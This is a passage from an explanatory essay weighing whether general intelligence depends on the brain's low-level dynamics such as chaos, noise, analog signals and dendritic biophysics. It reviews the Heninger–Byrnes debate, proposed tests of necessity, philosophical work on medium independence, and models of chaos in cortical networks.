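# What evidence would show that general intelligence needs the brain's low-level dynamics

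## What are low-level neural dynamics, and who says intelligence needs them?

Low-level neural dynamics are the physical changes in neurons (the brain's signalling cells) and synapses (the junctions between them) over milliseconds to minutes. They include changes in the voltage across cell membranes, the opening and closing of molecular pores, and the passage of small packets of chemicals from one cell to the next, which sometimes fails. These changes happen at a lower level than any algorithm the brain may run. Digital computers have physical dynamics too, but engineers design them so that small physical variations don't affect the result. For example, a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a small change in its voltage doesn't alter which one it holds.

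Some researchers and philosophers conclude that human-like intelligence depends on something digital machines lack or can copy only very inefficiently. Others think that evolution built useful computations out of the material available, and that the same computations would work in silicon. Much of the recent literature is about consciousness, or whether a system has experiences at all. Intelligence is about what a system can do, so an argument about consciousness doesn't necessarily apply to it, though writers often use arguments about one to support claims about the other.

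### Neurons, real and artificial

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections, according to the April 2025 Quanta Magazine article *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches that receive signals (the dendrites), and a long fibre that sends signals on (the axon). At rest, the voltage inside the cell is roughly 70 millivolts lower than outside. Ion channels, protein pores in the membrane, open or close in response to voltage or particular chemicals. When they open, charged atoms such as sodium, potassium or calcium flow through and change the voltage.

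If the voltage near the base of the axon rises past a threshold, sodium channels open in large numbers. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops back, all within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell's dendrites. Some neurotransmitters make that cell more likely to spike, and others make it less likely. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with activity, and most neuroscientists think this is a large part of how brains learn.

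The artificial neuron began as a drastic simplification of all this. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 gave every connection an adjustable weight, so that the machine could learn by changing its weights when its predictions were wrong. The unit in a present-day network is a close descendant:

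y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset, and f is a fixed function. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and 0.25, and no offset, the sum and the unit's output are both 1. If the second weight is −0.75 instead, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The standard way to find that direction in a network with many layers is backpropagation, which came into wide use in the 1980s.

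In a standard artificial neural network, a single number replaces the synapse, with its transmitter, receptors and transmission failures. The network also leaves out the dendritic tree, the membrane and spikes, so it makes no difference whether one input arrives three milliseconds before another. Neuroscientists often use a model with an intermediate level of detail, the point neuron, which sums its weighted inputs in one place and may produce spikes over time but has no dendrites.

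Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish", because nervous systems are not wired that way. It certainly fails as a description of the brain, but an inaccurate model of a neuron could still be a good component for an intelligent machine. In the same article, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI as the discovery of "new routes to intelligence" rather than a re-creation of biology. To show that Cobb's criticism implies a limit on machines, someone would have to identify a feature missing from the framework and show that an intelligent machine needs what it does.

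### Chaos, analog signals and fine biophysics

Chaos is the most frequently mentioned candidate. In the technical sense, it is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in starting state grow exponentially until the outcomes are unrelated. Suppose two copies of a network of neurons start out identical except for a difference of one part in a million in one voltage, and the difference doubles every ten milliseconds. After twenty doublings, or a fifth of a second, the difference has grown about a millionfold and the copies are firing in unrelated patterns. Noise, by contrast, is random variation from physical sources, such as a synapse that fails to release its transmitter when a spike arrives. A chaotic network would magnify one such failure into a difference across the whole network.

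A digital computer stores numbers to a finite precision, so it cannot follow the exact path of a continuous chaotic system. Some philosophers have argued from this that computers cannot be conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) responds that the atmosphere is also continuous, yet digital weather models are still useful. A model that cannot predict next month's actual weather can still produce realistic storms. In the same way, a digital system might capture what matters about a brain without reproducing any particular brain's activity spike for spike.

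Analog dynamics are computation by continuously varying physical quantities instead of discrete symbols. Cobb's example is a neuron in maggots that fires faster the more the body stretches, so its firing rate represents an amount. Each spike is still all-or-none, and only the rate varies smoothly. The philosopher Corey Maley, whose view *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports, holds that a representation is analog if its magnitude rises and falls with the magnitude of what it represents, whether or not it varies continuously. The maggot's neuron fits this definition. Yet a digital computer can also store the stretch as a number and act on it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* raises the question of whether the brain's analog methods are just its way of implementing a function that a digital machine could also implement, or whether the analog character itself matters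 for consciousness. The same question applies to intelligence, where it is easier to test because performance can be measured.

Fine biophysics covers ion channels, dendritic branches, receptors, signalling molecules and supporting cells in more detail than simple neuron models include. In a point neuron, which is one such simple model, the joint effect of two synapses active at the same moment is the sum of their weights, wherever they sit. In a real neuron, two such synapses close together on one branch may open enough channels to set off a dendritic spike, a local electrical event in that branch, and the response then exceeds the sum. If the synapses are on separate branches, their effects may just add. The response therefore depends on the position of the synapses as well as their strength, but a list of weights records only strength.

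*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises Milinkovic and Aru's "biological computationalism", which holds that the layers of the brain cannot be separated. In their view, ion channels, dendrites and whole-brain rhythms are so densely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. Their subject, again, is consciousness. But if they are right about the coupling, a wiring diagram alone is unlikely to be enough to reproduce a brain's abilities. It is less clear that the coupling would be a problem for a machine that was never a copy of a brain.

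### What counts as general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. This definition combines breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, with learning efficiency, which is how little experience it needs to learn a new one. A system can have one without the other. Quanta Magazine notes that artificial networks train on billions of images or words, more than a person could get through in a lifetime. Such a network may write, translate and program competently and still have needed far more examples than any student. A maggot can do very few kinds of task, but it learns enough from its own small stock of experience that one maggot differs from another.

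The distinction between breadth and efficiency affects what a result can show. If a digital network passes a wide enough range of tests, that is strong evidence against the claim that breadth requires living neurons, but something in neurons might still explain why people need so little practice. Showing that some molecule helps animals learn from a single event would bear on efficiency and hardly at all on breadth.

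People in this debate also disagree about how much a system must be able to do to count as generally intelligent. Jeffrey Heninger, a sceptic about machine intelligence, uses what he calls the Annie Oakley definition, after the song lyric "anything you can do, I can do better". He includes the ability to create new skills, which a list of existing skills would miss. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms and is not a sceptic, also sets a high standard. In *Foom & Doom 1* his test case is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. The language models of the time fell short of his definition. He thought they lacked a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that had yet to be discovered, which is nearly the opposite of saying that they lacked the complications of the living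 cell. Both men define intelligence by what a system can do, without mentioning neurons, so whether it needs a particular kind of hardware has to be argued separately.

### The exchange between Heninger and Byrnes

Heninger and Byrnes had argued about this directly. On 28 September 2023, Heninger published *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, and Byrnes replied in the comments. Heninger was then a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop.

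Heninger points out that engineers design digital hardware to keep each bit definitely 0 or 1 despite microscopic jitter in the chip, whereas brains have no such safeguard. He argues that chaotic behaviour is possible at any scale in the brain, so no intermediate level shields the behaviour of the whole brain from random molecular events. He concludes that whole brain emulation, a simulation faithful enough to stand in for a real brain, seems impossible on an ordinary computer. He adds that nobody had got it to work even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Artificial general intelligence seemed to him more plausible than emulation but still "extraordinarily difficult or impossible".

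Heninger's argument is weaker when it moves from emulation to general intelligence. He writes that an exact model of a human would be sufficient for general intelligence, and he doubts that a deterministic program with a simple random number generator attached could be such a model. Even if he is right, this closes only one route and implies nothing about systems that aren't built to model a human. He also expects machines to have particular trouble choosing their own goals, responding well to completely novel situations, and showing a kind of creativity that adds new options instead of recombining old ones. These abilities are serious candidates for what makes human intelligence special, but he doesn't connect any of them to the physics of neurons.

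Byrnes replied that people can invent quantum mechanics because their brains run algorithms that are good for that sort of thing, and that chaos is not what makes an algorithm good. Researchers have devised many algorithms that do impressive things, from playing Go to writing code, and when one falls short, nobody tries to fix it by adding more chaos. A method that works may produce chaos or complexity as a by-product, but neither explains why it works.

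Byrnes's other argument is that humans can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed in the environment in which human brains evolved. Natural selection therefore cannot have given the brain special machinery for it. People must learn it with a method that rests on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur, or that things are often composed of other things. Byrnes argues that a method that assumes so little cannot be impossibly intricate. His claim applies only to the learning algorithm, since what an engineer ends up knowing about rockets may be arbitrarily intricate.

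Heninger agreed that brains run algorithms if "algorithm" means anything that gets a thing done, but not if it means something a programmer could write in Python. He compared neurons with the parts of a quantum computer, which an ordinary machine can imitate only with an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes accepted as a coherent possibility that neurons might solve some subproblem very fast, in a way that chips cannot, and that this might be extremely helpful for human-like intelligence. But he saw no reason to believe it, and asked which subproblem Heninger had in mind.

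Heninger did not name one, but he reasoned that all known cases of human intelligence go with a brain, that brains consist of neurons, that the dynamics of neurons look very different from the dynamics of bits, and that maybe those differences are important for some of what brains can do. He wrote that similar intelligence may one day prove possible on a computer too, but that this had not happened yet, even for extremely simple brains.

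With its "maybe", this claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't support much. Every intelligent human also has a liver, and that doesn't show that intelligence needs one. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) makes the general point that the human brain is one solution to the problem of intelligence, shaped by one evolutionary history, and that a machine need not resemble it to be adaptive. Another reader in the 2023 thread identified the missing step. It is a much stronger claim that anything able to do what brains do would run into the same chaos-related difficulties than that the differences matter to the brain, and Heninger's post easily gives the impression that he holds both. A feature might matter to the brain as built, take a prohibitive amount of resources to do without, or be necessary for any intelligent system. These are separate claims, and his four steps support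 at most the first.

Byrnes's argument is also limited, because the rocket case shows that the learning method is general in what it can learn, but not that it can run with little computation. A general rule might depend on some physical operation that neurons perform easily and chips perform slowly. Byrnes has a partial answer in an example he has used elsewhere, the small circuit of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Its mechanism is so complicated that researchers still don't understand it after decades of effort, yet it produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer can produce in one line of code. The example is persuasive for rhythms, but nobody can yet write down the function for human learning in the same way, so the claim that it too has a simple description is reasonable but unproven.

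### The claim that imperfection is the source of intelligence

Newer writers have made more ambitious arguments for Heninger's side. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal framework in which intelligence is "not strictly substrate-independent". Its supporting argument is mostly that an algorithm may be logically valid on any machine but waste energy on the wrong one. This position is weaker than the quoted phrase suggests, and people on the other side already accept part of it. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as an advantage of digital AI that the same system can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, but concedes that analog computation could in principle use less energy.

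Da-Zheng Feng and Hao-Xuan Du, signal-processing engineers at Xidian University in China, go much further. In their book-length paper *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits* (March 2026), they argue that the brain owes its power to its imperfections. By "non-ideal factors" they mean noise, irregular structure, differences between cells, and chaos. Digital engineering removes these to make circuits reliable, and they think this also removes the source of exploration, robustness and creativity. They conclude that the path to artificial general intelligence is mixed-signal hardware rather than larger digital systems. Such hardware computes with analog quantities and uses digital pulses to communicate over distance, as they say the brain does.

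Feng and Du start from biology that is mostly uncontroversial. A synapse releases transmitter with a probability that typically lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and identical stimuli can produce responses that differ by a factor of two or more. Noise can also be useful. In stochastic resonance, a moderate amount of noise can lift a signal over a threshold it is too weak to cross by itself. With too little noise the signal goes undetected, and with too much it is drowned out. Feng and Du put the gain at the best noise level at between ten and a hundred times. This shows that noise sometimes helps a detector that has a threshold, but their thesis that intelligence is proportional to the diversity a system can sustain is a much broader claim.

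Feng and Du use geometry to compare digital circuits with continuous systems. A circuit with N binary nodes has 2ᴺ possible states. Plotted in a continuous space of N dimensions, those states are isolated points with a total volume of zero, so a point picked at random from the space has zero probability of being one of them. The states of a continuous system fill a region with nonzero volume. From this difference, Feng and Du infer a "dramatic collapse" of diversity in digital circuits.

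The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't support the inference. Volume measures how many states exist, which is weak evidence of how many affect what the system does. Feng and Du themselves note that a continuous voltage can carry unlimited information only without noise, and they insist throughout the rest of their paper that neurons are always noisy. With noise, the rest of the brain cannot distinguish two voltages that are close enough together, so the number of usable levels is finite. Feng and Du also claim that a discrete machine cannot learn by gradients (small adjustments in the direction that reduces error) because its smallest step is always a jump. But deep learning, whose "spectacular successes" they acknowledge in their opening pages, does this on digital chips, using steps that are small enough.

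Feng and Du also argue against digital machines on performance, writing that present AI only recombines its training data and does not generate real novelty. That claim was already doubtful in 2026, because Quanta Magazine had reported a year earlier that deep learning was solving scientific problems that had stumped people for decades. On energy, they put the brain's advantage over digital systems at a factor of at least 1,736 in one passage and about 150 in another. Neither figure would show that a digital machine cannot be intelligent, only that it uses more energy. The sourcing also inspires little confidence, since the references for how transistor circuits lose power are to a paper on synaptic plasticity and a study of creativity and brain connectivity.

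Some of what they recommend may still be good advice. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that his team had made artificial neurons fire at different rates and found, in preliminary work from 2024, that their networks learned better. That supports the idea that variety is useful. But his team programmed the variety in, and he says that brain-inspired computing does not require chemistry, because a molecule's role can be turned into a step in an algorithm.

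Feng and Du face the same difficulty with the learning rule they propose for the brain. In this rule, connection strengths fluctuate at random, a signal broadcast across the whole brain indicates whether things are going better or worse, and each synapse keeps the fluctuations that coincided with improvement. They show that this is a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods engineers use to train ordinary artificial networks. The rule needs random fluctuations that are correlated with the broadcast signal, but it doesn't require them to come from an ion channel rather than a random number generator.

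## What would count as evidence that a feature of the brain is necessary?

Suppose a rat can learn in a few trials where a platform is hidden under cloudy water. An experimenter then gives it a drug that blocks one kind of receptor (a protein that responds to a particular neurotransmitter), and the rat can no longer learn the location, although it still sees and swims normally. The experimenter can fairly conclude that this animal needs the receptor for this kind of learning. But a small robot with a camera and a stored map can also learn where a platform is, without any such receptors.

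The drug result supports a claim of implementation dependence, which means that the brain, as built, fails without the feature, though another system might not need it. Practical necessity is the stronger claim that a system without the feature would need more resources than anyone could provide to be generally intelligent. Strict necessity is stronger still, and means that no system without the feature could be generally intelligent, whatever its resources. The robot can learn a location without the receptor and needs few resources, so the receptor is neither strictly nor practically necessary for that modest ability, although the rat still needs it.

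The three claims are nested. If a feature is strictly necessary, no system that runs on a practical amount of resources can do without it. A brain then can't do without it either, because a brain missing one feature would still run on a practical amount of resources. The inference doesn't work in the other direction, so experiments like the one on the rat can establish at most implementation dependence, however many are done. But if an animal keeps an ability with the feature completely gone, all three claims are false for that ability.

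Even some critics of the computer view of the mind accept that other systems may not need every feature the brain needs. *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) rejects the thesis that cognition is computation, but grants that a non-neural machine might produce cognition without preserving the brain's dynamics. Only an explanation of how the brain works would definitely have to preserve some of them.

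### Five tests

The tests below bear on different senses of necessity, and none of them is enough alone.

| Test | Favours necessity | Counts against necessity | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counterexample: look for a system that has the ability and lacks the feature | A wide search finds none | One turns up | Strict necessity, and practical necessity if the system is affordable |
| 2. Matched substitute: remove the feature and put in a simpler replacement with the same relevant statistics or input-output behaviour | The ability stays lost, however close the match | The ability returns | Implementation dependence; a success also counts against strict necessity |
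| 3. Resource proof: work out the least that any system without the feature must spend | The minimum is far beyond reach | Someone finds a cheap method | Practical necessity |
| 4. Addition: give the feature to artificial systems at equal compute and data | They do much better, and the lead grows with scale | They do no better, or the lead vanishes with scale | Practical necessity |
| 5. Persistent gap: compare many different designs that lack the feature | All fall short in the same place | One of them closes the gap | Practical necessity, and strict necessity more weakly |

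If a feature is strictly necessary for general intelligence, every possible generally intelligent system must have it, so one system without it would refute the claim. Failing to find such a system is much weaker evidence for the claim, and how weak depends on how many kinds of system people have tried. People can also disagree about whether a supposed counterexample lacks the feature. For example, a program that simulates dendritic spikes has no membrane, but it has units whose response exceeds the sum of their inputs. Anyone who claims that dendritic spikes are necessary should say beforehand whether they mean the membrane or the response.

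More often, people dispute whether the system has the ability. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call deep networks the most plausible examples to date of human psychological capacities in another material, including the recognition of speech and music. They add that showing this conclusively for any particular network would take more technical and philosophical work. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, objects to the argument that problem solving must be possible in many materials because an answer is the same whether a person speaks it or a screen displays it. Cao says this confuses the output of a process with the process itself.

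That is a fair objection to a claim that two systems have the same mental process. It is a much weaker objection to a claim about general intelligence, because a machine that solves a problem in a completely different way from a person has still solved it. But the test has to cover enough problems, including new ones, to rule out a machine that merely stores the answers.

A matched substitute corrects a weakness in experiments like the one on the rat. Removing any part of a working system may break it for reasons unrelated to the part's role in intelligence. Cao notes that neurons can't survive without glia, the supporting cells around them, so removing all the glia from a brain would abolish its intelligence without showing whether glia process information. A substitute tests whether the system needs the feature itself or only its effect. For instance, if a synapse fails to release its transmitter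 on half of all spikes, a modeller can make every synapse reliable and use a random number generator to block half the signals. If the network then works as before, it needed failures at that rate, but it didn't need them to come from a synapse.

Zenon Pylyshyn took this to an extreme in a 1980 thought experiment, which Cao quotes. Someone gradually replaces your brain cells with chips, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn thought you would probably go on speaking exactly as before. The hard part is matching that function. Cao argues that a cell's output should include lasting changes to its own state, because they alter how it responds later, and that speed matters too. For some purposes, the right unit to replace may be a single dendrite rather than the whole cell. A failed substitution is therefore hard to interpret, because the feature may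 do something that no substitute could, or the substitute may have left something out. Failure is stronger evidence that the feature is necessary if it persists as the match improves.

A proof about the resources a task requires can provide evidence without anyone building a working system. Computer scientists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the problem's size. For example, a task with n inputs might take n² steps with some feature and 2ⁿ steps without it. With 100 inputs, that's 10,000 steps against about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years for the second number, and each additional input would double that time. If general intelligence requires the task, such a proof would be excellent evidence that the feature is necessary in practice.

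Such a proof would have to cover every method that lacks the feature, including methods nobody has thought of. It would also have to hold for the cases an intelligent system meets, and for answers that are good enough as well as perfect ones. People often argue instead that the feature is hard to simulate, which is much weaker evidence. Cao points out that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation, and that enough differences of this size could make some simulations physically impossible. This is good reason to doubt that anyone will simulate a whole brain molecule by molecule. But whether the feature is necessary in practice depends on how hard it is to achieve general intelligence without it.

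These claims are easy to confuse because the same complaint can be about either the computing resources needed to reproduce what the brain does or the material the brain is made of. For example, critics say that neuroscientists focus too much on spikes and too little on everything else in the brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* observes that this could mean either that the brain's real computation is too complex for a digital machine to carry out in a reasonable time, or that what matters about the brain goes beyond computation. A proof about computing resources could support the first reading but is irrelevant to the second.

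Tests that add a feature to an artificial system can easily be unfair. If a more realistic neuron takes ten times as much arithmetic as a plain one, the plain network should get ten times as many neurons or ten times as much training. Both networks also need equally careful tuning. If the network with the feature still performs clearly better, that shows only that the feature helps. It becomes evidence that the feature is practically necessary if the plain network would need ever larger multiples of compute or data to keep up. Since experimenters usually program the feature in, as Ramaswamy's team did with its varied neurons, better performance would also show that the useful part of the feature doesn't require living tissue.

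Most people who say that machines lack something are perhaps thinking of a persistent gap between machines and brains. For example, Mazviita Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) points out that artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals. She finds this unsurprising, since the networks leave out the chemical processes that the brain's ability to change depends on. She may be right, but the networks also lack bodies, childhoods and a few hundred million years of evolution, and any of these might explain the gap equally well. If many different designs share the gap, fewer alternative explanations remain. To test whether one feature is responsible, someone would still have to add it and see whether the gap closes, or close the gap without it.

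### Why "all known cases have brains" is weak evidence

Heninger argues from the fact that human intelligence always goes with a brain. Billions of intelligent people have had neurons, but they don't count as billions of separate trials because they all inherited their neurons from the same ancestors. That shared inheritance would explain why they all had neurons whether or not intelligence requires them.

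As a rough calculation, suppose an unnecessary feature still has an even chance of being present in a lineage that evolves intelligence. Finding the feature in one such lineage is then twice as likely if it is necessary as if it isn't. If five lineages had evolved intelligence independently and all had the feature, the ratio would be 2⁵, or 32. With one lineage it is two, however many people that lineage includes. The even chance is an invented figure, and a feature already common in animals before intelligence evolved would have a higher chance, which would bring the ratio closer to one.

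*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* uses the same reasoning to pick out the basic operations that any adaptive system must perform. A feature that many species inherited from a common ancestor is old and has been kept by selection, but this doesn't show that adaptation requires it. Lineages that acquired the feature independently provide better evidence, because they suggest that solving the problem requires it. Some functions clearly don't need neurons, since an amoeba follows chemical gradients towards food and adjusts its metabolism to threats without a nervous system.

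An amoeba is far from general intelligence, and biology offers few intermediate cases that would help. Octopuses evolved large brains separately from vertebrates, but the brains of both groups are made of neurons, which their common ancestor probably already had. Evolution could not have produced silicon brains, so even several independent cases in nature would mostly show what intelligence requires of living cells.

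### Can different materials have the same mental function?

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different things, which they call multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the common example. Many philosophers think that different creatures could feel the same pain even if their physical states had nothing relevant in common. If that holds for everything that goes into intelligence, no particular material is strictly necessary for it.

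Much of the recent argument is about a narrower idea, medium independence. Chirimuuta explains the difference with mousetraps. They come in many designs, so trapping a mouse is multiply realisable, but every design has to deal with a mouse. A message in Morse code doesn't have even that restriction, and can be made of flashes, sounds or marks in a notebook, as long as short ones differ from long ones. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) contrasts this with digestion, which consists of particular reactions in particular substances. The dispute is about whether thinking is more like Morse code or digestion.

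Gualtiero Piccinini, of the University of Missouri, is on the side of Morse code. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, sets out an "argument from medium flexibility":

1. If a mechanism follows rules and different media could perform its functions, it is a computing mechanism.
2. The brain's cognitive architecture is, at least in part, a mechanism of this kind.

Therefore, the brain's cognitive architecture is, at least in part, computational.

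A rule here is any mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs. Piccinini draws on computational neuroscience to support the second premise. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron and over a hundred neurotransmitters, yet researchers find principles that don't depend on this detail. These principles relate incoming spikes to outgoing ones, and what matters about the spikes is their frequency and timing, which other materials could reproduce. He also cites deep networks, which match some human capacities using principles taken partly from neuroscience, in machines that are physically very unlike brains. He and Neal Anderson made a similar case in a 2024 book. In the 2025 paper, he argues at length that the brain's computations are nondigital.

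The argument concludes that the brain computes, but it assumes as one of its premises that the brain's functions could exist in another medium. Anyone who doubts that premise will have to look at the evidence for it, and the words "at least in part" leave open how much of the brain's work the premise covers.

Cao thinks the evidence points the other way. The more things something has to do, the fewer materials it can be made of. Philosophers' usual examples, such as a mousetrap, have one clean function, but brain tissue has many overlapping ones. ATP, which carries energy in cells, also serves as a signal between neurons. Nitric oxide acts as a messenger too, and glial cells called astrocytes regulate synapses and, in fruit flies, directly control a startle response. A replacement would have to do all of this together and at the right speed. Cao even suggests that nothing green could duplicate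 the brain's exact functions. Colour has no function in the brain, but probably no set of green materials has all the right chemistry.

The word "exact" matters because Cao limits these doubts, in a footnote, to the whole collection of an organism's mental functions in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer properties matter there and artificial models have had striking successes. General intelligence falls between these cases, since it is much broader than any specific capacity but may not require everything a human brain does.

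*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* points out that no one has ruled out that neurotransmitters themselves carry part of the brain's computation, along with spikes. If some do, then either not all of the brain's cognitive operations are computations, or existing mathematical theories don't describe the computations it performs, or some neural computations depend on their medium. That no one has ruled this out is not evidence that neurotransmitters do carry computation, though the paper aims to provide such evidence. If it succeeds, it will show something about how brains compute, but another system might still reach the same abilities without neurotransmitters.

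The philosopher Zoe Drayson replied to the chemical objections in *Defending the medium-independence of computation* (2025). According to Chirimuuta, Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information, just as electrical conductivity does in a chip. But Drayson argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, a set of rules for manipulating tokens, and that the definition of such a system includes no physical properties. Drayson concludes that computation in neurons is as medium independent as computation in electronics.

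Chirimuuta rejects that definition of computation and also asks why anyone should think the brain implements a formal system. Engineers invented digital computers to implement formal systems, but brains evolved without any such purpose, and scientists can describe the brain with a formal model even if the brain isn't running it. Williams (2025), in *Two senses of medium independence*, helps explain why the two sides seem to misunderstand each other. A description can be abstract because it describes a mathematical object, as the rules of chess do. A game played with radio-controlled helicopters on rooftops would still be chess if it followed those rules. A description can also be abstract because it leaves out details, as a sketch of a machine does, but that doesn't show that the machine would run without them.

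Drayson's point, if correct, counts against strict necessity for whatever part of intelligence is computation, but it doesn't address the resources that computation would require. Cao's objection is a problem for any plan to duplicate a brain's functions exactly in silicon, but not for other designs for an intelligent machine. The philosophical question may not have a single answer. In the symposium abstracts for *The Bases of Cognition* (Krickel, Coelho Mollo and Adolfi, 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo suggests that some ways of classifying mental capacities make them depend on their medium and others don't, and that the right choice depends on what one is trying to explain.

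The details of neurons might be the best available guide to how intelligence works without being necessary for it. McGrath and Russin make this point in reply to some philosophers who argue that the mind must be inseparable from the brain because studying the brain teaches us so much about the mind. They imagine a spectator trying to work out the rules of chess. The pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, which is a useful clue that they all move in the same way, but chess doesn't require pieces of that shape, since people can play it with coconuts.

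### Chirimuuta's practical medium independence

Chirimuuta thinks that debates about what is possible in principle have become unproductive. Even if the brain does implement a formal system, she writes, another version of it is not on the horizon if it would take a data centre the size of Asia. She proposes to ask instead whether the functioning of a system is practically medium independent, which requires two things:

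1. There is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. This description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities of the system that observation has established.

She uses "fundamentally different material" to mean, for example, inorganic matter in place of living cells. "Feasibly" means that the laws of nature allow it and that it would need no more resources than humans can reasonably be estimated to have, without assuming unrealistic new technologies. She admits that a breakthrough in computing or power generation could overturn a judgment about what is feasible.

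The same description has to meet both conditions, and the two are in tension. The first allows any level of detail, even a map of every molecule, but each added detail makes the description harder to implement. Chirimuuta holds that current artificial networks meet the first condition and fail the second, because they roughly track the brain's electrical signals and omit its chemistry. A molecular description might meet the second, but she thinks it would fail the first. She concludes that the brain is very probably practically medium dependent, mainly because independence would have required too much energy to evolve. She also expects quantum computation to be practically medium dependent, and says that today's deep learning models arguably are too, since only specialised hardware can feasibly run them.

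Practical medium dependence is easy to confuse with practical necessity. It concerns how hard it is to reproduce one system's functions in another material, whereas practical necessity concerns how hard it is to achieve general intelligence in any system that lacks the feature. Emulating a whole brain could be impractical, as Heninger's doubts suggest, even if general intelligence is feasible in a system without the feature.

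The two differ on the second condition, which covers all of the brain's known cognitive capacities. Chirimuuta leaves out non-cognitive tasks such as maintaining the cell membrane. She has good reason to require so much, because scientists constantly build models that capture a few of a system's behaviours, and if that were enough, almost anything would count as another version of almost anything else. Her standard seems right for a claim that a machine is equivalent to a brain.

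General intelligence is a less demanding target than human cognition as a whole. Caffeine keeps people alert by blocking receptors for adenosine, a molecule that builds up in the brain during waking hours. A full account of human attention would have to include this. But a machine that never got drowsy would be no less intelligent, even though it would lack one of the brain's known cognitive characteristics. For general intelligence, the second condition would require only a description that accounts for the breadth of human abilities and how efficiently people learn.

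Chirimuuta considers "human-like AGI" infeasible on digital hardware. She defines it as the integrated suite of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She doesn't rule out that artificial networks may show, or already show, "an alien form of information processing" that people may want to call intelligence. But she also argues that the brain has no clean boundary between its cognitive properties and the rest, so even this lower standard could be hard to meet. If attention, motivation and quick learning all depend on the same chemistry, and no simpler mechanism can provide them, then a description adequate for general intelligence might have to include most of what her second condition demands.

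## Is the cortex chaotic?

Heninger's doubts about brain emulation rest on the idea that the brain amplifies microscopic disturbances into large differences in activity. Researchers have looked for this mainly in the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which handles much of perception and planning. Cortical neurons fire irregularly and respond differently to the same stimulus from one trial to the next. Chaos could produce this variability, but so could noise or signals from elsewhere in the brain that the experimenter can't observe.

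### How fast errors grow

A single number measures how fast two nearly identical copies of a system drift apart. If d(0) is the difference between them at the start, then for as long as it stays small it changes on average like this:

d(t) = d(0) exp(λt)

The system is chaotic if λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If λ is negative, differences between the two copies shrink, and they end up doing the same thing.

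Suppose errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 20 milliseconds, so λ is 50 per second. An error of one millionth of full size then reaches full size in 20 × ln(1,000,000), or about 276 milliseconds. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely delays this by only 20 × ln(10), or about 46 milliseconds. Even with the 16 or so digits that computers commonly use for such calculations, the copies would be unrelated in about three quarters of a second.

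The exponent is easy to measure in a simulation. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026), in *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, run two copies of a network, record how far apart they move at each step, and then pull the second copy back to its original distance from the first. The average growth per step gives λ. Both copies receive the same noise, so any divergence comes from the network itself. Nobody can do this with a living brain, because nobody can return it to an earlier state, so the evidence about real cortex is indirect.

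### Why theorists expected chaos

In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed that large networks with random connections become chaotic when the connections are strong enough. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) uses a version of the 1988 model. Each of its N units has a firing rate that varies smoothly, and each connection weight is a random number with mean zero and variance g²/N, so g sets the overall connection strength. Without outside input, activity dies away if g is below 1, but continues indefinitely with a positive λ if g is above 1. Strong input can stop the chaos because it pushes units onto the flatter part of their response curve, where a small change in input hardly alters the output. With g at 3, Zhao and colleagues find that chaos weakens steadily as a constant input gets stronger, and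 disappears when the input reaches about 4.15 in the model's units.

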